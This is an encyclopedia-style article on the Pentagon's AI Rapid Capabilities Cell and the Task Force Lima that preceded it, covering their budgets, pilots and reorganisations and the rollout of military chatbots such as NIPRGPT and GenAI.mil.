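# The Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

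## Task Force Lima, the generative AI task force that came first

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell was a Pentagon team set up to bring generative AI into military and office work. The Pentagon announced it on 11 December 2024, the same day it closed Task Force Lima, a temporary group whose recommendations the cell was supposed to carry out. The task force provided the cell's list of jobs for AI to help with and much of its thinking about the obstacles.

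Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content in response to prompts. The Pentagon was mostly interested in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and especially in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ran both the task force and the cell. The office formed in 2022 from four older data and technology organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO, the Pentagon’s AI-accelerating office, undergoing restructuring before presidential transition*. The cell's partner, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), buys commercial technology for the military.

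Software needs an authority to operate, a formal security approval, before it may run on a military network. Test and evaluation means checking, before and during use, that a system works and is safe for its purpose. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Radha Plumb, who headed CDAO in 2024, explained test and evaluation as checking whether the models do what you want and avoid doing what you don't want.

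### Eighteen months to answer a question

The Pentagon created Task Force Lima in response to ChatGPT, according to its commander, Navy Capt. Manuel Xavier Lugo. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and by the following summer Pentagon officials had realised they needed to work out whether the military should use such tools, with what safeguards, and how it would buy and maintain them. Lugo gave this account at a think-tank event in March 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave the task force 18 months. Without a deadline, Lugo said, the department would "start studying this problem forever." Lima is the word for L in the military spelling alphabet, and the L stood for large language model. The planners widened the remit to all generative AI before Hicks signed the charter, but kept the name.

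Hicks set five objectives on 10 August 2023, in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023):

- speed up promising generative AI projects and solutions that several services could share;
- draw scattered research and development into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions for their effects on doctrine, training, staffing, facilities and policy as well as equipment;
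- educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate the Pentagon's dealings on the subject with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and companies.

This was a broad mandate for a small group with little formal power. Lugo, a supply officer with almost 30 years in the Navy, had a core team of about 15 people, and the task force could not issue policy itself. It drafted recommendations for CDAO's leadership to approve, he told DefenseScoop in *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. It extended its reach through a much larger network of part-time contacts, which by the end of November 2023 included 491 people inside the Pentagon and 266 at 122 companies, according to the task force's own slides, CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023). Lugo later put the community of practice at more than 800 members across the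 Pentagon, universities and industry, in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. Membership could mean very little, however. Lugo had said of the early contacts that some wanted to take part and others were only watching.

### From hundreds of proposals to 15 areas

The task force began by opening an online portal where anyone from junior enlisted personnel to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, could propose a use for generative AI. It had received 184 proposals by November 2023 and close to 230 by the following March. In about 60 per cent of cases people were asking only for a chatbot, Lugo estimated in Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). Even simple uses carried risks. Lugo said a tool that summarises a day's email could leave out a message ordering you to a meeting with your boss.

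The slides include a more military example. A planner at a combatant command, a headquarters that directs US forces in a region or field of operations, has to update a war plan with many pages of annexes. His team feeds the documents into a language model along with current intelligence and logistics data. The logistics officer asks the model about fuel consumption under the preferred course of action, refining her prompts as she goes, and the model returns draft summaries that cite the source documents. Planners check the drafts closely. The listed risks include misread data, output that contradicts military doctrine, and users who assume the model knows the subject.

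That example was hypothetical, but a logistics trial took place in early 2024. It was part of the ninth of CDAO's Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series in which combatant commands try new software about every 90 days. Staff had to quickly recommend how to move supplies, some with a generative AI tool that showed its sources and others without one. Air Force Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, described the comparison at the same event as Lugo. He said in general terms that language models had proved valuable for finding information and writing first drafts, and that they were neither a panacea nor a "Pandora's box". He gave no scores, so the trial is good evidence that the Pentagon was testing such tools with working staff, but weaker evidence that the tools helped.

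By the end the task force had looked at hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, which CDAO put under two headings.

| Warfighting | Enterprise management |
|---|---|
| Command and control, and decision support | Financial systems |
| Operational planning | Human resources |
| Logistics | Enterprise logistics and supply chain |
| Weapons development and testing | Health care information management |
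| Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Legal analysis and compliance |
| Intelligence activities | Procurement processes |
| Information operations | Software development and cybersecurity |
| Cyber operations | |

The list shows where there was demand for generative AI, but it does not rank the areas by risk or by how well current models perform. Lugo warned that the proposals reflected only the imagination and knowledge of the people who submitted them. The stakes also vary widely between areas. At a symposium in February 2024, Lugo avoided questions about whether language models could control autonomous weapons, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Ten months later, "uncrewed and autonomous systems" was one of the 15 areas.

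### Rules for the meantime

While it collected proposals, the task force also wrote interim guidance on using public chatbots, which Lugo said it produced within 30 days of its founding. CDAO kept the document internal, but a spokesperson described the main points in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The guidance did not ban the tools, but it asked each part of the Pentagon to write down the risks of a given use, decide which it could accept and justify the choice. Staff could enter only material that the Pentagon had cleared for release, which ruled out classified information and personal and health data. They had to check anything they produced with AI's help and remained accountable for it. The guidance encouraged them to label such documents.

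Lugo thought of these as outer limits, within which any service could be stricter. He had no objection to the Space Force's temporary ban on its members using web-based chatbots, which it imposed over data security. Hicks told reporters in late 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a condition of operational use.

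### Four findings and what followed from them

Only an outline of the task force's conclusions is public, in CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, released with the news of the cell. CDAO wrote that there were many possible uses and that units had begun pilots, meaning limited trials with real users. But the pilots were already running into "substantial challenges", especially in expanding beyond a trial. CDAO recommended continuing to start pilots quickly and making it easier for the best of them to spread. It gave no count of the pilots and no example of one that stalled, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. At least one product, the Pentagon's later chatbot platform, has since spread widely, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

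CDAO's second finding concerned the technology's weaknesses. Models hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. Nobody can fully explain how they reach an answer, and they bring new security weaknesses. Testing had been on the task force's agenda from the start. Lugo wanted a scale like the one for self-driving cars, where a car may be good enough for one kind of road but not another. The Pentagon would set a standard for a task such as summarising documents, and a model would have to meet it. According to the slides, a first evaluation framework was due by the end of 2023, but a year later CDAO still found the available testing methods limited. It recommended placing test and evaluation teams inside the pilots and giving users plain-language guidance on what the models can and cannot do. It looked to industry and universities to address underlying faults such as hallucination,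 and wanted the Pentagon to spend its own research money only where commercial products fell short of military needs.

Skilled people and computing power were both scarce. Many pilots existed because a particular commander understood the technology and could work with its developers, and even the most advanced pilots lacked enough computing power. Plumb had raised the same worry in July 2024 in Defense One's *Pentagon's generative-AI task force is trying to answer a lot of questions* (2024), listing energy, the choice between cloud services and the Pentagon's own machines, and the movement of data between them. CDAO recommended more AI education across the force and buying computing capacity. It also advised the Pentagon to tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing it expected to need, so they could plan. Building frontier models in-house was never a serious option. Lugo estimated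 that each would cost about half a billion dollars, not counting the cost of updating them, and saw no point in competing with the handful of companies that could do it.

The last finding was that the Pentagon's buying procedures suit hardware and its network approvals move more slowly than the security problems of generative AI. A model can therefore be out of date by the time an office has bought and approved it. Lugo compared the newest models to animals in "the wild" and the Pentagon to a zoo, and described his task as getting the animals into cages where staff could use them safely. CDAO proposed provisional authorisations for language-model services at the main cloud providers, licences for frontier models on Pentagon systems, and an acquisition strategy covering a tool's whole life. It also wanted one office's authority to operate to be accepted elsewhere in the Pentagon, and suggested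 using generative AI to speed up the approvals.

Another recommendation concerned secrecy. A language model can combine individually harmless facts, such as those in maintenance manuals, in ways that reveal where a unit will be and when. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), Lugo had called a classification guide for language models one of his required deliverables. The executive summary doesn't mention a finished guide, and it lists this kind of aggregation among the problems that still needed research. In the meantime, CDAO wanted to expand two secured experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, to keep staff from typing sensitive material into commercial ones.

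### What the public got to see

The final report was in its last stages in July 2024 and due in August, according to *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* (DiNardo, 2024). It did not appear that month. By late October, DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024) reported that Pentagon spokespeople had not granted the interview with Lugo or a colleague that the outlet had been requesting since August. They had also not directly answered questions about the status of the report and other deliverables, or about whether the task force would close or turn into something else. A spokesperson replied that the task force had "consistently delivered a range of insights to senior leaders", that CDAO was reviewing the findings against a national security memorandum on AI that the White House had released that week, and that more details would follow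 before the end of the year.

Plumb said on 11 December that the task force had submitted a detailed report and that CDAO was releasing its executive summary, according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. In July 2026 CDAO's page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* still offered only that "publicly available executive summary", and no full version has come to light since. The list of proposed uses is also missing. Other federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, has noted. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that CDAO, which the Pentagon had just renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had also removed basic details of its structure and priorities from its website.

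Some of the practical work also ran late. In February 2024 Lugo expected to open a sandbox within 30 days, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Generative AI Task Force Releasing New Exploration Tool Soon*. A sandbox is a separate environment where staff can try out AI tools safely. That spring he said it would open "soon". In December Plumb announced that the cell's first two sandboxes would open in mid-January 2025.

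### Closing the task force, and opening a cell

Plumb presented the closure as a success. She said the Pentagon had planned on 18 months, but within 12 the task force had recommendations concrete enough that it was time to carry them out. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) noted that on the original schedule the recommendations would have arrived in early 2025, after Plumb and the other Biden appointees had left.

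CDAO had recommended in writing that the Pentagon end Task Force Lima as an independent unit and divide its work among the offices responsible. Lugo had expected something similar. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, he said he would not declare the mission complete until every task was finished or had a new owner. Cybersecurity documents, for example, might go to the Pentagon's chief information officer. He thought it was too early to say whether the Pentagon needed a permanent body.

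CDAO leads all eight tasks in the summary, while DIU, the chief information officer, the military departments and others only support it. The summary doesn't mention a new cell, but its first task, supporting pilots and experimental environments with DIU's help, comes close to describing what the cell was for. In a reorganisation that same month, Plumb also gave the cell CDAO's work on testing, AI assurance and the responsible use of generative AI. Some of the task force's people moved to the cell, though Lugo went to another project. Jon Elliott, the cell's deputy director, called it the "natural evolution" of the task force.

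The cell matched the recommendation to keep experimenting fairly well, but it went largely against the idea of spreading the work around, because it put much of the work in one team that reported directly to the head of CDAO. Plumb planned for the team to run pilots in the priority areas and for a separate group to take the successful ones to more users. It was less clear who would make the harder institutional fixes. Plumb expected the pilots to help work out how to combine commercial models with classified data, but an acquisition strategy and approvals that apply across the whole Pentagon depend on offices that a small team inside CDAO did not control.

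## The cell's budget, its pilots and what became of it

The cell controlled $100 million and had a plan for four pilots. At the launch, Plumb gave dates for most of the plan, so it can be compared with later events, though there is little evidence of them. No results from the pilots have come to light, nor has any official statement on whether the cell still exists.

### The job and the director

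The cell's work had three steps, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. The team would find promising tools and test them in quick prototypes. It would then judge whether a tool helped its users and could work on a larger scale. If so, it would distribute the tool through the Pentagon's established procurement channels. The work was to fall within Task Force Lima's 15 areas. Plumb also wanted the cell to define what computing power, development tools and data the Pentagon would need to build AI at scale, DefenseScoop reported.

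The partnership with DIU was partly a response to the task force's finding that pilots struggled to grow. According to Clark, in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, Doug Beck, then head of DIU, expected the two offices to build standards, policy and requirements into a project from the beginning. He thought the technology would then spread faster and more reliably. Companies could pitch to CDAO by sending a video to its online marketplace, or to DIU by sending a written brief.

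Jonathan Elliott was the cell's public face. An aerospace engineer, he had led CDAO's testing and assurance work and had earlier worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. By June 2025 he had risen from deputy director to acting director. His official CDAO biography, *Jonathan Elliott*, later described him as the cell's "founding Director". If someone else held the post in the first months, the name is not publicly known.

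### $100 million in four parts

Breaking Defense reported that all of the cell's money came from research and development funds for fiscal 2024 and 2025, which stay usable after the year for which Congress provides them.

| Amount | Purpose | Timing given at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Awards to small and non-traditional companies working on generative AI | Mid-January 2025 |
| $35 million | Four pilots using frontier models | "Immediately" |
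| $20 million | Computing power and four sandboxes, one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Two in mid-January 2025, two by summer |
| $5 million | Trials with users in the Global Information Dominance Experiments | During the quarterly experiments |

The pilot money averages $8.75 million per pilot. The biggest share of the cell's budget was for small companies, through the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme. CDAO received about 400 initial applications for that money, which would have given each applicant $100,000 if split equally. Plumb said the proposals ranged from commercial uses in health care and financial management to autonomy in combat.

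These sums were modest by the Pentagon's standards. CDAO's technology directorate had more than $340 million in fiscal 2024 alone, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. The cell's whole budget was about a fifth of what Lugo thought one frontier model would cost to build. It could pay for testing commercial models and perhaps adapting them, but not for giving them to the whole workforce.

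CDAO's fact sheet on the cell also listed purchases outside the $100 million: data services from Scale AI, tools for testing models, business software, translation, and contracts with the software firm Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Counting them overstates the cell's budget. The $100 million was planned spending, and how much of it the cell spent is not public.

### The plan for a pilot

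Two of the pilots were for warfighting and two for enterprise management. Combatant commands and other Pentagon organisations would supply the users, and the work would proceed in 90-day increments, matching the schedule of the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Staff would use a model during an experiment and tell its developers in real time what worked and what did not. The developers would improve it for the next round.

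Tools that tested well and that users liked would get more money for wider deployment, run by CDAO, one of the services or another part of the Pentagon. Plumb refused to say when that might happen, because it depended on how the technology performed. As a comparison, she said CDAO and its partners had taken about nine to 12 months to deliver a first working version of a data-sharing system for the combatant commands. At that pace, the cell would have had something in use by the end of 2025.

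Plumb said of the testing that "better brakes make faster trains". The required reliability would vary, because a mistake with health records carries different risks from a mistake in an autonomous system. Elliott later said in SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* that the cell would test each prototype throughout its development instead of waiting for one large test at the end. Each round would show whether the tool had improved or worsened its users' performance, and the team would use the results to plan its next work.

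Elliott also wanted the pilots to help the Pentagon estimate how much computing power it needed and work out where to buy it and how to pay for it. In Elliott's view, a prototype that solved a particular logistics problem would also be a reason to adopt generative AI across logistics. That is a large step, because a model that is good at finding spare parts may be poor at planning fuel deliveries, and $8.75 million would not pay for many separate trials in one field.

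### Six months after "immediately"

In the interview, about six months after the launch, Elliott said the teams expected to start building prototypes that month and wanted to deliver them within the year. Plumb had said the pilots would start immediately, though she may have been counting planning and contracting as part of them. Even so, a programme designed for quick trials had taken as long as two 90-day increments to reach the point of building something.

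He could not discuss the use cases in detail because they were classified, but he mentioned some general fields. These were financial analysis, auditing and human resources for office work, and complicated logistics and the analysis of large or patchy datasets for military work. He also said companies would build the prototypes under a contract, which he did not name. Soon afterwards, on 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced contracts with four AI companies for similar work. He may have meant these, but that is a guess.

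His other public remarks were about what the technology could do in general. At a conference on 4 June 2025, he said chatbots brought "massive productivity gains" to people at their desks, MeriTalk reported. He was especially interested in agentic workflows, in which a model carries out several steps after one instruction. His example was asking a model to list the components on his home computer's motherboard. The model could identify the board, search the internet, extract the relevant data and put it in a spreadsheet. He gave no figures from a military trial.

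The sandboxes and small-business awards are even harder to trace. The awards and the first two sandboxes were due just before Plumb left office. No announcement that any of the four sandboxes opened has come to light, nor has a list of the winning companies. This does not mean that nothing happened, because some awards may be in federal contract databases without the cell's name on them, and a sandbox on a military network could open without publicity. But there is no public evidence to show whether the $60 million was spent or whether it was spent well.

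In March 2026, GovConWire's *How DOW's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) was still citing the same $100 million and Elliott's remarks from the previous June to advertise an appearance by him. It mentioned no finished pilot. An event advertisement is a poor guide to secret work, but GovConWire had an obvious reason to mention a finished pilot if it knew of one.

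CDAO was also shrinking during these months. DefenseScoop reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left since the start of the second Trump administration, and that the office had abolished its technology directorate to save money. A CDAO official said the effect on the mission was minimal because the other directorates had their own technical staff. A CDAO (2025) chart from 13 February 2025 still included a director for the cell, so the cell survived at least the first weeks of the new administration. It is unknown whether the cell lost people later.

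### A "Frontier AI" line for fiscal 2026

The cell's initial funding covered only two fiscal years. For 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to fund an initiative called Frontier AI, which looks very much like a continuation of the cell. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a commercial summary of the request, describes quick prototypes and experiments with generative AI companies and combatant commands. The initiative would also set criteria for taking on new pilots and help the Pentagon buy models centrally for networks at different levels of classification.

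That is close to the cell's job description, with the addition of buying at scale. But HigherGov does not mention the cell and gives no separate amount for Frontier AI. Alpha-1, the programme that contains Frontier AI, had $53.3 million in fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon requested $582.6 million for 2026. Most of the work HigherGov describes is different from the cell's, such as data labelling, simulation and a cloud service for US and allied forces. Part of the increase comes from moving existing activities into the programme. The request is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the cell's kind of work to continue, but it doesn't show that the cell would do that work or that the cell's budget had grown elevenfold.

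### Moving down the hierarchy

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Until then, the head of CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary, who runs the Pentagon from day to day. The move put a second layer of management between the cell and the deputy secretary.

The Congressional Research Service called the realignment "an effective demotion" in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The change also undid an earlier reform. CDAO's main predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the chief information officer. Hicks had CDAO report to the deputy secretary instead to give it more power.

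Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the armed forces would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*, he said the change would have made more sense if the military were much further along in using AI. He added that Feinberg's memo left open what would happen to CDAO's links with the combatant commands. This was a practical problem for the cell, whose pilots needed the commands as users. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called the demotion "pretty risky". He thought it could work only if the services had already adopted AI so widely that they no longer needed a powerful central office to push them.

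Officials replied that the move would add no layers of review and would combine research and deployment in a "powerful innovation engine". CDAO (2025) said it would speed up the department's adoption of AI, as the White House's AI Action Plan required. One former official said that making AI an ordinary part of the Pentagon's business would be welcome, but that a research office seemed an odd place from which to deploy it quickly.

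A precedent cited by the Congressional Research Service supports the critics. DIU had once reported to the research chief too, and senior officials reportedly felt that this "impeded its influence". Congress then required DIU's director to report directly to the defense secretary. But in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), CDAO's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said in May 2026 that having one technology chief had let the office work much more quickly. He was defending his own organisation, but he had seen nine months of the new arrangement, whereas the critics were speaking as it began. Shanahan's worry about the combatant commands seems not to have come true. According to CDAO's *Organization*, the office has since launched projects with Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command.

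### Seven projects and a new title

Those projects came out of a new AI strategy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Michael would lead all of the Pentagon's innovation work as its single chief technology officer. Michael had already taken control of DIU as well as CDAO the previous August, Breaking Defense reported, so both of the cell's parent organisations now answered to him. Hegseth organised the AI work around seven "pace-setting projects", which CDAO listed on its website:

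- Swarm Forge, in which elite military units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems;
- Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike;
- Ender's Foundry, for simulations;
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years;
- Project Grant, for a more dynamic approach to deterrence;
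- GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform;
- Enterprise Agents, for using AI agents in office work.

Three of these projects cover areas that had been part of the cell's work. Agent Network covers command and control, decision support and operational planning, all of which were on the task force's list. GenAI.mil gives staff the desktop chatbots that Elliott had promoted, and Enterprise Agents applies his agentic workflows to administration. The projects also share the cell's emphasis on speed. CDAO says Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days, the same period that Plumb had set for one increment of a pilot. Hegseth gave CDAO 30 days to decide how to measure each project's deployment speed and wanted a report at least monthly after that, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.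 Speed is easier to measure than usefulness, but the cell's original plan had made wider deployment depend on whether a tool helped its users.

Elliott's job title changed around this time. An official biography from after September 2025, CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*, lists him as director of the cell. A later version lists him as deputy chief for the "Enterprise Mission Area" and the cell directorship as a past position. Both versions describe his work in almost the same way, as leading the Pentagon's adoption of frontier AI and giving military users access to it through experiments.

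Most likely, CDAO absorbed the cell into its enterprise branch and the pace-setting projects, and Elliott took the work with him. This is an inference, because no notice closing the cell has come to light. CDAO's own history supports it, since it includes the launches of GenAI.mil, Swarm Forge and Agent Network but omits the founding of the cell. An undated list of CDAO's leaders includes neither a director for the cell nor Elliott. It names David Jin as acting deputy for enterprise, a post he could have held before or after Elliott.

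There is some evidence, none of it strong, that the team was still at work in 2026. GovConWire was still calling Elliott the cell's director in March. The cell's CDAO page was still online in July and described the pilots in the present tense, and someone had edited it to use the Pentagon's new name. But web pages and conference biographies often go out of date. CDAO has also been moving older products into the new projects. In June, CDAO (2026) announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policies, to GenAI.mil, and cited Hegseth's memorandums of 9 January as the reason.

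### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent noted that the order did not change existing AI laws, and it did not mark a technical milestone. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would surpass human-level general intelligence.

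Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, as saying, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." The cell had been set up to make prototypes. The Pentagon promised to continue existing programmes without interruption and named two that the office supports: the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence, and the War Data Platform.

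The office's new website lists only Stanley and Mapes as leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who ran Maven, and gave her no updated account of how the office is organised. An anonymous source told her that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, said that new teams often reorganise, but that hiding who is in charge makes a difficult transition harder. Since the Pentagon will not say who runs Maven, the office's large and well-known flagship programme, readers are unlikely to learn from the office's website what happened to four small classified pilots.

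## Chatbots for the workforce, from NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The cell's most visible work is GenAI.mil, a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots. The cell drove its launch on 9 December 2025, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Elliott was the cell's director around that time, but CDAO did not name him or explain what his team had done. The cell had originally planned to try each tool with a smaller group for 90 days before giving it to more users, but GenAI.mil went to the whole workforce at once. By then, the services had been running their own chatbots for about 18 months.

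### Keeping staff off public chatbots

A public chatbot sends whatever you type to the company that runs it, which may keep the text. Air Force leaders worried that troops would put sensitive data into such systems, so they decided to offer an approved one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Collen Roller, who created NIPRGPT at the Air Force Research Laboratory, expected only the laboratory's staff to use it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure Mission Ready GPTs*, he said he had thought many others would bypass government systems and use ChatGPT, and was "completely shocked" to be wrong.

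The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. Roller said his team had three people. Officials called the chatbot an "experimental bridge" in the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. Staff could practise on it at no cost to their units while commercial products went through security checks. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the time it ended.

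Amanda Bullock, the laboratory's AI lead, never expected NIPRGPT to last. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, she called it a research experiment and hoped that commercial tools would far outdo it. People mostly used it to summarise and draft documents and to write code. Both pilots and engineers used it for coding.

### How NIPRGPT answered a question

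NIPRGPT could search a user's own documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The Air Force restricts details of the system's design, but the technique usually works like this. A sergeant might want to know, for example, who must approve a hotel that costs more than the normal rate.

1. She uploads her base's travel rules to her workspace.
2. Software splits the rules into short passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
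3. She types her question. The software turns it into numbers too and picks out the few passages that match best.
4. The software adds those passages to her question and sends everything to the language model.
5. The model writes an answer from the passages and from what it learned in training.

The model needs no retraining, and it can answer from documents that have never been on the internet. But if the search retrieves an obsolete rule, the model may write a confident answer based on it. The model may also add details that appear in none of the retrieved passages. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that users are responsible for checking the output.

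NIPRGPT was authorized to operate at Impact Level 5, the highest of the Pentagon's sensitivity grades for cloud systems that hold unclassified data. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still has to protect, such as some procurement documents. NIPRGPT's own rules were stricter. Besides classified material, they barred users from entering export-controlled data, health records and personally identifiable information. Colleagues could not see a user's uploads unless the user shared them, but the government reserved the right to monitor and inspect everything on the system.

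### The Army's block and the Army's alternatives

In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, explained the decision in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He said the first government chatbots had been great for training but were not secure enough for personal information and sensitive contract data, though he did not cite a leak. He also stressed record-keeping, because the Army must keep documents and release them under freedom-of-information law whether or not AI helped to write them.

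The Air Force did not mention the Army in its FAQ that July, but it wrote that independent assessors had checked NIPRGPT's security and that a certified team of military hackers had tested it extensively. Both services' positions may have been reasonable, because the Army was free to judge the system's risks differently from the officials who had approved it. Four months before the block, CDAO had recommended that parts of the Pentagon accept each other's approvals, but the Army, one of the largest, refused to accept this one.

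The Army also had a commercial replacement almost ready. In May it launched the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace under a five-year, $49 million contract with Ask Sage, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*. Ask Sage connects users to models from several companies. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said the models check each other's answers and conventional software runs further checks. About 19,000 people joined in under 45 days, helped by a 30-day free trial. After the trial, units pay for subscriptions based on how much text they process, which AFCEA described as token-based pricing.

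In June CDAO paid Ask Sage $10 million to extend the workspace to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense for one year. That was about the average annual cost of the Army's own contract. Garciga said of the earlier tools that "everybody was doing a science project," and he saw no reason for the military to build what companies already sold.

One of those projects was CamoGPT, which the Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping in 2024 to answer questions using Army doctrine and training material. Thousands of people used it each day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out*. Unlike NIPRGPT, it could handle some classified information.

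### One platform for three million people

Shortly before GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael argued for using commercial AI across the whole Pentagon. He said in DefenseScoop's *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* that four companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that people already used their products at home. He wanted to give the Pentagon's three million users access to the models and let them learn through use. Six months later, he said in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that staff had previously not known where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed.

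GenAI.mil appeared as a pop-up on people's screens with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Staff in one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Hegseth told everyone to log in and start using the platform in their work immediately. At first they could use only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model with Impact Level 5 approval. Officials said OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude would follow.

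| Tool | Builder or supplier | Users | Network or data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force Research Laboratory | Air Force and Space Force, later the whole Pentagon | Unclassified network, Impact Level 5 | Undisclosed; reportedly included Gemini and Claude (Air & Space Forces Magazine) |
| CamoGPT | Army AI Integration Center | Army | Controlled unclassified and some classified information | The Army's statement named none |
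| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Ask Sage | Army, later combatant commands and central Pentagon offices | Army cloud, controlled unclassified information | More than 23 by January 2026 (DefenseScoop) |
| GenAI.mil | CDAO, with commercial suppliers | Whole Pentagon workforce | Unclassified network, Impact Level 5 | Gemini; Grok and ChatGPT since August 2026 |

By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool instead. The Navy went furthest by making GenAI.mil mandatory for its users.

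NIPRGPT's users bore much of the burden of the move to GenAI.mil. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026 but moved the date up to 31 December 2025 after GenAI.mil opened. That left users three weeks to move, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Chat histories and workspaces would disappear, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force told people to export or recreate anything important but gave them no export tool. Finished memos and slides should already have been in official archives, so users were most likely to lose working material, such as reference collections and unfinished drafts. The Air Force also conceded that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

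The Army avoided an abrupt cut-off by keeping its older tools alongside GenAI.mil. It returned CamoGPT to research, mainly as a place to test AI agents, and left the Ask Sage workspace running. As a result, some duplication remained that a single platform could have ended.

### Complaints and workarounds

The first reactions to GenAI.mil were mixed. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that Gemini was one of the best models the Pentagon had given its staff, if not the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company, and said it covered points he had not thought of. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, but they lacked military terminology. One defence official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, and another feared that the Pentagon was locking itself into separate commercial products.

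CDAO had promised free training sessions at the launch, but a week later users said they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide. An Air Force enlisted leader refused to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in 30 of those Michael counted as users, and there was a waiting list.

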